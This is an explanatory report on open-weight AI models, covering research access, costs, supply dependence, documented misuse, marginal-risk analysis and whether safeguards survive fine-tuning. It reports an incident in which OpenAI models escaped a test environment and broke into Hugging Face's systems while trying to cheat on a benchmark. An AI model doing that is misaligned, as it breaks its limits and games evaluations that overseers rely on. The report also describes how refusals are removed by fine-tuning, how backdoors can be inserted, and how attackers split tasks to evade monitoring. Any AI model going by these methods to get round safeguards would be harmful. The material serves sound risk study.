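Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model arrives at its answers. They need the intermediate numbers that the model calculates to produce each token, which a hosted service does not normally return. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that re-expresses those numbers as a combination of a few "features". Many features match something a person can recognise.

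Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, trained two sparse autoencoders on the full 671-billion-parameter R1 and described them in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*. One feature corresponds to backtracking, where the model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a feature while the model runs. When Goodfire strengthened a feature for division, R1 swapped the operation in a multiplication problem.

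R1 also responded in ways that Goodfire had not seen in other models. Strengthening some features too much made it return to its normal behaviour, and only a further increase made it incoherent. Goodfire suspects that R1 detects the disturbance and corrects for it. If so, suppressing dishonest answers by adjusting features could be harder in reasoning models. These were early observations, and Goodfire had not tested the explanation systematically. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for features behind reasoning in models of R1's type.

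Few people can do this work on the largest models. Goodfire published databases of its results partly because R1 is too big for most independent researchers to run. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reports recording the internal activity of Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking over 3 billion tokens. The recording produced 33 terabytes of data and would take about six hours on ten servers with eight processors each.

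### Repeating an experiment

Open weights also let a researcher return to exactly the same model years later. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology published since 2018, of which 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Of those 20,575 papers, 71.6 per cent used at least one version that the provider had deprecated (scheduled for retirement) by June 2026, and 34.3 per cent used at least one that the provider had already shut down. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used from these companies was no longer available.

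Anyone who kept the weights of DeepSeek's retired V4 Flash can still rerun an experiment on it. The results may differ slightly, because hardware and software settings affect a model's output.

Not all research needs open weights. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for showing that something is possible, or for producing solutions that people can check independently. They consider open weights sufficient for measuring and comparing models, but only sometimes sufficient for explaining a model's internal mechanisms, which may also require the training data or code.

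Dong and colleagues also found that researchers mostly use small open models, with a median of 8 billion parameters. Use of models above 70 billion parameters was more concentrated in a few institutions. On the Gini index, where 0 means equal use and 1 means one institution accounts for all of it, use of these large models scored 0.90 in 2026, while use of models with up to 10 billion parameters scored about 0.82.

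Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles and found that open-weight families accounted for 44 per cent of papers in the first half of 2026 that used a single model family. Chinese models drove the recent growth, and researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight model. Dunivin concludes that this is not a general turn toward open science. It seems right that scientists do not necessarily choose open models for reproducibility, but other laboratories can still repeat an experiment run on Alibaba's Qwen.

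### Private data and weak connections

Self-hosting can keep data on the user's premises, which especially appeals to hospitals and governments. Stanford HAI cites a March 2025 report that at least 72 local government agencies in China had built localised versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems.

Mozilla acknowledges that closed services come with security audits, compliance with US health-privacy rules and promises not to retain data, which a self-hosting organisation must arrange for itself. In its survey, 26 per cent of developers named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge, almost as many as named computing costs. Self-hosting removes the risk that a provider misuses the data, but a badly secured hospital server can still leak it.

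Downloaded weights also work without an internet connection. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis offline from a model on their phone. Mozilla gives no figures on accuracy or number of users. The example supports releasing small models more than models the size of V4 Pro. Models under 10 billion parameters also make up about three-quarters of downloads, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026).

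### Small languages and specialist tasks

A company selling a closed model has little reason to improve it for a language with few paying customers. If the weights are open, speakers of that language can fine-tune the model themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so most communities have to start from a model someone else has built. Even Singapore's national AI programme chose to build its flagship language model on Alibaba's Qwen3, according to Stanford HAI.

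Mozilla's leading example is a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. That licence is much more restrictive than DeepSeek's MIT licence, so the example supports local control of AI more clearly than it supports unrestricted release. The Swiss public consortium, by contrast, published its data. Both projects needed people and money to build their own models, and downloading Qwen does not provide either.

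### Lower prices

Any company can host a model with public weights, so the hosts have to compete on price. The price of performance comparable to GPT-4 fell from about $20 per million tokens to $0.40 in the three years to mid-2026 (Business Standard, 2026, summarising Mozilla's July report). Mozilla attributes much of the fall to open models, especially to price cuts in 2024 after Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's models appeared. Better chips and more efficient software would have lowered prices anyway, and the figures don't separate their effect from that of open models.

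By September, according to Tom's Hardware, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index and cost 60 per cent as much. It was two points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and cost 30 per cent as much. These prices are per token, so a model can lose its price advantage if it uses more tokens on a task. V4 Pro was not always the cheaper model in CAISI's tests.

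Large customers have strong financial reasons to switch to open-weight models. 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's article drawing on the Financial Times, reports that the American telephone company AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day, runs about 40 per cent of its AI work on open models and aims for 70 per cent within a year. Saving ten cents per million tokens across all its usage would be worth about $1.6 million a year. The dating company Tinder's projected annual AI bill rose from $1 million in January to $10 million in July, and the company has begun sending some requests to open-weight models.

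AT&T is probably not typical. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found in August that open-weight models were still far from the norm in business, though more popular in highly regulated industries. Mozilla's survey found that open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

Low prices may not last either. On 16 August DeepSeek raised its prices for generated text by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first list-price rise for an open model in Mozilla's data. Another company can still host the same weights and charge less, a protection that customers of a closed model lack. But Mozilla estimates that open models handle about a third of AI use and earn only 4 per cent of the revenue. Someone has to pay to train the next model, and Stanford HAI considers it uncertain whether open-model developers can stay in business in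 the long term.

### Dependence on a few firms or one country

Many companies depend on very few AI suppliers. Three providers account for about 88 per cent of US companies' production use of AI through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), though this count probably misses self-hosted copies. The article's author works for Reflection, an American start-up that develops open models.

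People who have downloaded a model can keep using it even if its developer stops supplying it. Customers of Anthropic's hosted models had no such protection in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from supplying its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national, including those living in the United States. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone, as Fortune (2026) reported. Fortune later suggested that the order may have had more to do with the government's relations with Anthropic than with foreign use. Fable 5 had a list price again by August, but customers had lost access because of a dispute in which they had no part.

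For many users the alternative is Chinese:

| What was measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face, November 2023 to March 2026 | Chinese models 1.15 billion, American 723 million, European 163 million | Lambert and Brand |
| New modified versions of open models, February 2026 | 70% built on Chinese models | Lambert and Brand |
| Open-model tokens through OpenRouter, January 2026 | 72.7% from Chinese models | Lambert and Brand |
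| Open-weight choices in single-family scientific papers, January to June 2026 | 60.5% Chinese models | Dunivin |

Download counts are a rough guide. Automated software tests download small models repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves millions of people with it adds only one to the count. Among large models, Lambert and Brand found that OpenAI's gpt-oss and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super did far better than is usual for their size, and DeepSeek V3.2 did worse. Still, the measures in the table agree on the overall direction.

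The dependence this creates varies with how people use the models. Huawei markets DeepSeek's models through its cloud service in South Africa, and a customer there relies on a foreign operator much as Anthropic's customers do. Singapore is less dependent because Alibaba cannot withdraw the Qwen3 weights. It may still need Alibaba for a successor model, and Stanford HAI warns that Beijing's support for open release could end.

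Open release also spreads the use of models more than their development. In February 2026 people downloaded Qwen models 153.6 million times, more than twice the combined total for eight other leading developers. A flaw in Qwen could therefore reach a great many products.

### Defenders running their own tools

The July letter's signatories argue that as attackers turn to advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to find weaknesses and respond to attacks, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). A security team that hosts its own model can use it on confidential logs without sending them to another company, adapt it to its own network, and keep working if a provider refuses a request or goes offline. NVIDIA likewise argues that defenders without such access are constrained "at exactly the moment speed matters most".

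Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) contrasts this with the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update them. It also describes an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. The incident supports the signatories' claim that keeping weights private does not make a model safe, but it is not evidence that open weights would have helped Hugging Face defend itself.

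Open models still trail closed ones in cybersecurity, so a security team that relies only on open models may face attackers with better tools. Attackers can also download the weights, so releasing them helps defense only if defenders gain more from them than attackers do.

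## What misuse does open release make easier, and how much risk does it add?

Once people download a model, its developer cannot monitor their use, refuse their requests or cut off their access. The best-documented harm so far is the use of open-weight image generators to make sexual imagery, including images of child abuse. Hackers also use open-weight language models, though they could have done some of the same work through a hosted service. Fears about biological weapons rest on tests of what models can do rather than on incidents.

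A single release may add little to these risks if similar models are already available, but many releases together can still add substantially to them.

### Controls that end with release

The operator of a hosted service can block a dangerous request before it reaches the model, or a dangerous answer before it reaches the user. Developers can publish the same filters with the weights, and honest deployers may well install them, but anyone who has the model can easily switch them off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). The only remaining safeguard is then the refusals the model learned in training, which a determined user can also remove.

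Open release also makes misuse harder to monitor. An attacker can split a harmful task into questions that each look harmless, and an operator who keeps logs may notice the pattern. When a model is self-hosted, only the user has the logs. In *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, De Gregorio (2025) adds that investigators then struggle to trace an attack to a particular model. In *Dark models*, Lee (2026) argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. Some monitoring remains possible when people rent computers to run a model. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note that dedicated hosting companies know which models their customers use and could work with the developers.

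A company that hosts a model can also check who its customers are. The US government's June order to keep foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 made sense only because Anthropic controlled access to it. Such an order could not work for a model that people have already downloaded. A developer can try to limit who receives the weights, but Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, from 2023, as evidence that such limits are hard to enforce.

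Being able to withdraw a model matters when a fault appears only after launch. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main chatbot models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released four months later and that was downloaded more than three million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could not have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded.

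Because the developer cannot patch every copy of an open model, attackers also have unlimited time to study its weaknesses. In the International AI Safety Report 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that attackers may also use the open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. Searching for these weaknesses on a closed model directly would be harder because its operator controls and monitors use.

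### Harm without an attacker

Open release can also cause harm that nobody intends. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning fairly safe models on harmless data brought out harmful behaviour. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model to write discharge letters. The letters may improve while the model becomes more willing to answer dangerous questions, and the hospital's checks would probably cover only the letters. A deployer therefore needs to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning, because the developer tested a different set of weights.

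Closed models have this problem too, since several of the experiments used fine-tuning services that their developers sell. Those developers can at least monitor how customers use the service and withdraw a modified model that turns out badly.

Products built on a model also inherit its flaws. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a weakness to deliberate attacks. Such a flaw could spread widely, since most new modified models are built on a Chinese one. Many people may also handle an open-weight model before it is deployed. Casper and colleagues warn that any of them could insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, and that it is then hard to work out who is responsible.

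### Misuse on record

According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse images. Kapoor and colleagues describe several incidents in which people used open models to make sexual images of others without their consent. Such images existed before open models, and one automated account on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques. But open models let people tailor a generator to a specific person. Once someone shares the tailored version, people without technical skill can use it on a phone or laptop.

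This is strong evidence that open release can do serious harm, but it concerns image generators small enough to run on ordinary devices. DeepSeek's V4 models produce text and require a server, so the evidence doesn't directly apply to them.

The record is less clear for language models. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and Casper and colleagues cite research that found some tuned specifically for malicious tasks. De Gregorio describes Xanthorox AI, which appeared on criminal forums in early 2025, as purpose-built for cyberattacks and designed to run on private servers. These examples show that such tools are available and presumably in some demand, but not how much damage they have done. Unfiltered models also have legitimate uses. Kapoor and colleagues mention researchers who needed one to simulate how people behave online, including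 their abusive language.

Two cyber cases from 2026 involve DeepSeek by name. In one, which the security company Palo Alto Networks described in July, a Chinese-speaking attacker based in Zhuhai connected a DeepSeek model to an open-source agent program and directed it through Telegram. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when a first attempt failed, the agent searched by itself for other known software flaws and ranked them. Its automated break-in attempts failed because the targets required a login or had a vulnerable setting switched off. The attacker stole some data by working manually, but did not fully compromise any intended target.

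The researchers consider the attacker's progress more important than the campaign's result, since the attacker now has a working automated process and keeps improving it. It is uncertain how much open release contributed, because Poireault does not report whether the attacker ran the weights or paid for DeepSeek's hosted service. The hosted service would have been enough for this campaign. The attacker also tried closed tools from Anthropic and OpenAI to a limited extent.

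In a second, broader case, Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports an estimate by TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and to write malicious software. TeamT5 could not always identify the model, but it found that DeepSeek's models were popular because they perform well and users can customise them. The timing does not prove that AI caused the increase, let alone that open weights did.

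According to TeamT5, as reported by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), the hackers knew that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was more capable but chose DeepSeek because it was cheap and had looser protections against misuse. If removing safeguards took no effort, the looser protections would hardly matter to these groups. So either refusals still hinder skilled attackers, or many of the attackers use the hosted service, where they cannot alter the model.

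### Biological weapons

A biological attack could kill far more people than most cyberattacks, so developers test for this risk even though the evidence is indirect. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately well-funded state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

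Opus 4.6 is a closed model, so Anthropic can filter its answers. The best open-weight models have since caught up with later Anthropic models on general benchmarks, which is why people worry about an open model with the same capabilities and no filter. General benchmarks are weak evidence of ability in laboratory biology, however.

There are reasons to doubt that open release adds much risk. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which access to a language model gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for an attack. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also has to carry out the physical work. The studies used much weaker models than today's, so their results are now a less reliable argument than the point about physical work.

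### Who could misuse the largest models?

V4 Pro needs a server with eight expensive processors. Few individuals own one, but an attacker can rent one. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues used a price of $1.80 an hour for each processor of an older type. Even at twice that price, eight processors would cost about $29 an hour. For light use, it is cheaper still to use a copy hosted by another company.

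Recent tests suggest that the cost per attack is also low. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) describes results that the UK's AI Security Institute published on 8 December. On a simulated small company network, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for Mythos 5. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. Each successful attack cost about $42. Kimi refused none of the tasks, so the testers did not need to modify it.

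With so few attempts, these results can't show which model is better, but they suggest that the two are close. Moonshot published Kimi's weights about five months after the US government restricted access to Mythos 5. The simulated networks had no human defenders, so a real company with a competent security team would be a harder target. Neither model got through the institute's most difficult network, though two newer OpenAI models had.

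A cloud company knows who pays to rent its hardware and may notice abuse, so an attacker who needs complete secrecy has to buy hardware and employ people to run it. Those who can do this are probably governments and well-funded criminal groups. Fine-tuning a very large model for a harmful purpose takes even more money and skill, but if one group does it and publishes the result, everyone else can download it.

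Zhang argues that developers should state which attacker they have in mind before they test a model, and proposes describing the attacker by six characteristics: technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The same model may greatly help a skilled programmer who knows no biology but be of little use to a state laboratory, and a test that doesn't specify the attacker can't distinguish these cases.

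### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the extra risk that a release creates:

marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the model − risk if it does not

The second term is not zero, because attackers already have search engines, older software and other models. If a model only repeats what an encyclopedia says about a disease, its marginal risk is close to zero however alarming the answer looks. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating it:

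1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those existing risks and defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

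When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list, they found that six had left steps incomplete. This did not make the studies wrong, but it meant that they could not establish an increase in risk by themselves. It also helped explain why experts disagreed so sharply, as they were often answering different steps. Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two examples:

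| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups or states | Individuals and online groups |
| Existing risk | Attackers have long had automated tools | Photo editing and face-swapping software |
| Existing defences | Several layers of security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms can remove known images |
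| Evidence of added risk | No known successful use of open models | Vast numbers of images and several real incidents |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Hard, because the models run on ordinary devices |
| Main assumption | Defenders keep access to better tools and use them | People will go on misusing models that are already public |
| Conclusion in early 2024 | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

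The first conclusion is now out of date. Attackers have since used open-weight developers' models to look for flaws to exploit, and a downloadable model has matched a restricted one in the British tests. The main assumption is also less certain. The best closed models are still ahead, but a defender without access to them may have nothing better than what an attacker can download. The 2024 answer can't be assumed to still hold, though repeating the steps might not produce a high estimate, since defenders have better tools too.

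Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot determine whether a model should be released. It does not weigh the added risk against the benefits, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Zhang also notes that studies can only be compared if they use the same starting point, and researchers often can't agree on one.

### The American review of 2024

The US government soon took up the idea of marginal risk. In October 2023, President Biden ordered a review of powerful AI models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, conducted the review and received 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published that July, concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or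 that they never would be.

NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* therefore advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time" but to keep the option available. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence in the meantime and be ready to act. This evidence would include the delay between a closed model gaining an ability and open models matching it, which would show how much time was left to prepare.

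The review predates DeepSeek's R1 by six months, so its judgement of the evidence is out of date. But one of its warnings still applies. NTIA acknowledged that proof of a serious risk might arrive only after someone had developed or released a model that posed it. If the model's weights were already open, it would be too late to reverse the release.

### How small increases add up

Bengio and colleagues point out that judging each release by its marginal risk can allow the total risk to become unacceptable, even if each release adds an acceptable amount.

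An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that the chance of some serious harm is 1 per cent a year, and that ten developers release models one after another. Each release raises the current chance by a tenth. After *n* releases the yearly chance is

1% × 1.1ⁿ

The first release raises the annual chance of such an event to 1.1 per cent, and its developer can fairly call the increase small. The tenth raises it to about 2.6 per cent. If the chance then stayed the same, the probability of at least one such event over ten years would be about 23 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if nobody had released anything.

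All ten developers passed the same test because each measured the increase from the level left by the previous release. If the rule were instead that the yearly chance must never exceed twice its original level, the eighth release would fail.

Real risks may not follow this pattern. If ten models have the same capabilities, the second to tenth may add almost no risk, because an attacker needs only one. Better defences could also lower the starting level between releases. The example applies to a series of models, each somewhat more useful to attackers than the last, which is roughly what open-weight developers have produced so far.

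### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the model. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal rates are the wrong measure, since an attacker can change the model after downloading it. OpenAI therefore trained its own harmful versions and kept them private.

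OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first is whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach the company's "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second is whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

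The imagined attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not have built such a model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers, who had the company's best training methods, made the model comply with nearly all unsafe requests and then tried to make it more capable in biology and cybersecurity. They compared the result with the closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

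| Test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge in biology | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |
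| Four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About level | 3–5 points above R1-0528 with web access |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated computer networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

The modified model beat the human expert baseline on the long written answers but remained below it at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code in private, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

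OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the model had not reached the High threshold in either area. Wallace and colleagues found that on most biology tests, an existing open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss or better. OpenAI went ahead with the release.

That second finding depends on which open models were already available when gpt-oss was released. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had kept their models closed, gpt-oss would have been a large advance on anything the public could download, even with the same abilities. The answer to the first question would not have changed, because that question compares the model with a fixed level. Once released, gpt-oss became part of the baseline for the next developer's model. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could therefore reach High without any single large step.

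The researchers also did not give the rival open models the same harmful training, so they probably underestimated those models and overstated what gpt-oss added. But their training dataset was fairly small and their agent software was simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result and made the final decision itself, although SecureBio helped with some of the tests.

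Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call the comparison a moving target. They write that within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released models of similar ability without publishing a comparable study, and hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards had appeared. The gpt-oss study is still a much better basis for a decision than a refusal rate, but its conclusion applies to the models of August 2025 and does not show whether V4 Pro or Kimi K3.1 Pro adds risk.

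### Where the two sides disagree

Supporters of release can point out that closed models are not safe either. Users get past their safeguards with carefully worded requests, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safer without examining its defences. Wei (2026) makes the same point in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, about the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's closed models carried out. Opponents can answer that OpenAI responded by pausing some of its testing systems and adding safeguards, which it could not have done for copies on other people's computers.

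Hugging Face used Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 to help investigate and contain that break-in, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). The US government was considering a ban on open-weight models at the time, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*. This is one case, at a company with unusual expertise in AI, but it shows that a defender can use such a model in an emergency.

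It is unclear whether defenders gain more than attackers overall. A defender has to protect against every flaw because an attacker needs only one that works. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts leaned toward thinking AI would favour attackers, at least in the short term. Kapoor and colleagues reply that defenders have better access to their own systems and can search them first. That helps organisations with the staff to fix what they find, but a small hospital running old software may learn of a flaw at the same time as its attackers and take months longer to act. The balance is much worse for sexual imagery because the victim has no system to repair.

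Both sides also struggle with uncertainty. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's parliament that current tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Opponents of release conclude that an irreversible decision needs a wide margin for error. But if developers had to prove safety, they could never release anything, even the small models that help farmers and researchers and pose little danger. Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits of release may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous.

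Perhaps the hardest argument for opponents of open release to answer is that withholding one model achieves little if a competitor soon releases a similar one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the best current closed models in 2027, according to Martin. But a delay of a few months helps if defenders use it to find and repair flaws, and every developer can give the same excuse for releasing. The argument is also much stronger for a developer that matches an existing open model, which barely shortens the time defenders have to prepare, than for one that publishes the first open model at a new level of capability, which ends that time.

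## Can safeguards be built into the weights so that they last?

No known safeguard is permanent once people have the weights, but some take far more work to undo than others. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked best, mainly against specialised knowledge in biology. Trained refusals usually vanish after a little fine-tuning, and knowledge that developers try to erase from a finished model tends to come back almost as fast. Hacking is harder to guard against because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming.

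### Why refusals are easier to undo than ignorance

A model picks up most of its knowledge in pre-training. Refusal training comes afterwards and changes when the model answers, but leaves that knowledge in the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cites the view that safety training is often a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. If so, fine-tuning only has to remove the refusals, not teach the abilities again. In OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals without making the model less capable.

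If a model never learned the material, an attacker has to find suitable documents, judge whether they are correct and train the model on them. That takes more data, and probably some knowledge of the subject.

### How researchers measure durability

To test a safeguard, researchers play the attacker. They fine-tune the protected model on the subject it is supposed not to know, and record how much training it needs to catch up with an otherwise identical model that has no safeguard. They can count this in steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights), in tokens or examples of training data, or in money. Steps alone can mislead, because one step may use a few sentences or many pages:

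tokens used = steps × texts per step × tokens per text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran one of the longest such attacks. It used 305 million tokens over a little under 10,000 steps, each with 16 texts of 2,048 tokens. The attack ran for about 17 hours on two H200 processors, which would cost about $120 at $3.60 an hour for each processor.

The data would cost far more. The attack used 24,453 documents from WMDP, a fairly harmless research collection on subjects close to weapons work. Its creators reported spending more than $200,000 on the collection and its accompanying tests. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suspect that good data is a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing power, though nobody knows how much data a real attack would need.

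### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model that knew ordinary biology but little that would help someone make a biological weapon. They filtered the training data in three steps:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from the WMDP documents.
2. A program searched every training document for these terms. About 92 per cent of the pre-training documents contained too few of them to need a closer look, and stayed in.
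3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and rejected those it rated as risky.

The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering, each on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that matched the keyword list, or 8.42 per cent of the pre-training documents.

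The filtered models did no better than chance on weapons-related biology questions without multiple-choice options, and they showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the weapons-related knowledge either, which matters to a hospital or school that adapts a model for its own use.

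The filters removed a lot of harmless text. Even with the classifier, they removed an article on a college basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid, a news story about oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting software. They also removed research on hepatitis B and Crohn's disease, a loss that matters more for a model meant for doctors than for a general chatbot. O'Brien and colleagues expect better classifiers to reduce these errors, but acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

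Filtering words and phrases instead of whole documents can keep more of the useful text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, hid individual medical words and phrases from their models and left the rest of each document in place. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities. The largest model filtered this way predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The model with token filtering scored around chance on two medical exams and slightly worse in biology, but the tests showed no other loss of general knowledge.

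In these experiments, filtering helped the model recognise what it should refuse, despite the worry that a model ignorant of a subject might be worse at this. After refusal training, the model with the medical words removed declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more everyday requests. Filtering also worked better in larger models, which is encouraging, although DeepSeek's V4 Pro has almost 900 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study.

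### Supplying what the model lacks

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer given the right scientific abstract. Their filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. A search tool could supply the same text, and V4 Pro accepts a million tokens at once, enough for several books.

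Still, an attacker who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help, so a model that depends on search may add little risk for questions with a short published answer. It could add more when the hard part is combining many sources or putting them into practice. Multiple-choice results from a 6.9-billion-parameter model are a poor guide to how well a much larger model would handle those tasks.

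### Training meant to resist tampering

Another approach is to train the finished model to resist tampering. A program simulates tampering, checks whether the unwanted behaviour returns, and adjusts the weights to make the same tampering less effective. It also trains the model on ordinary text to keep it useful.

In later tests, two groups found that TAR, a well-known method of this kind, struggled against fine-tuning, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues therefore left it out of their comparison and instead tested circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal calculations when it processes harmful text. Earlier studies had found circuit breaking effective at suppressing unwanted knowledge, and one rated it the most resistant to tampering of the methods it compared.

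Before any tampering, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions. But fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, even in a version trained against simulated attacks.

A safeguard can also hold against the attack it was trained on and fail against another. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, trained six copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to refuse questions about invented facts on film directors. Three copies had ordinary refusal training, and three had extra training to resist a known way of editing refusals out of the weights. After that kind of edit, the copies with extra training kept 89 to almost 100 per cent of refusals, and the ordinary copies kept none. After eight steps of hostile fine-tuning, the fewest the researchers measured, refusals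 in all six copies had fallen to 20 per cent or less. The extra training may have made some difference before the eighth step, but hardly enough to matter to an attacker.

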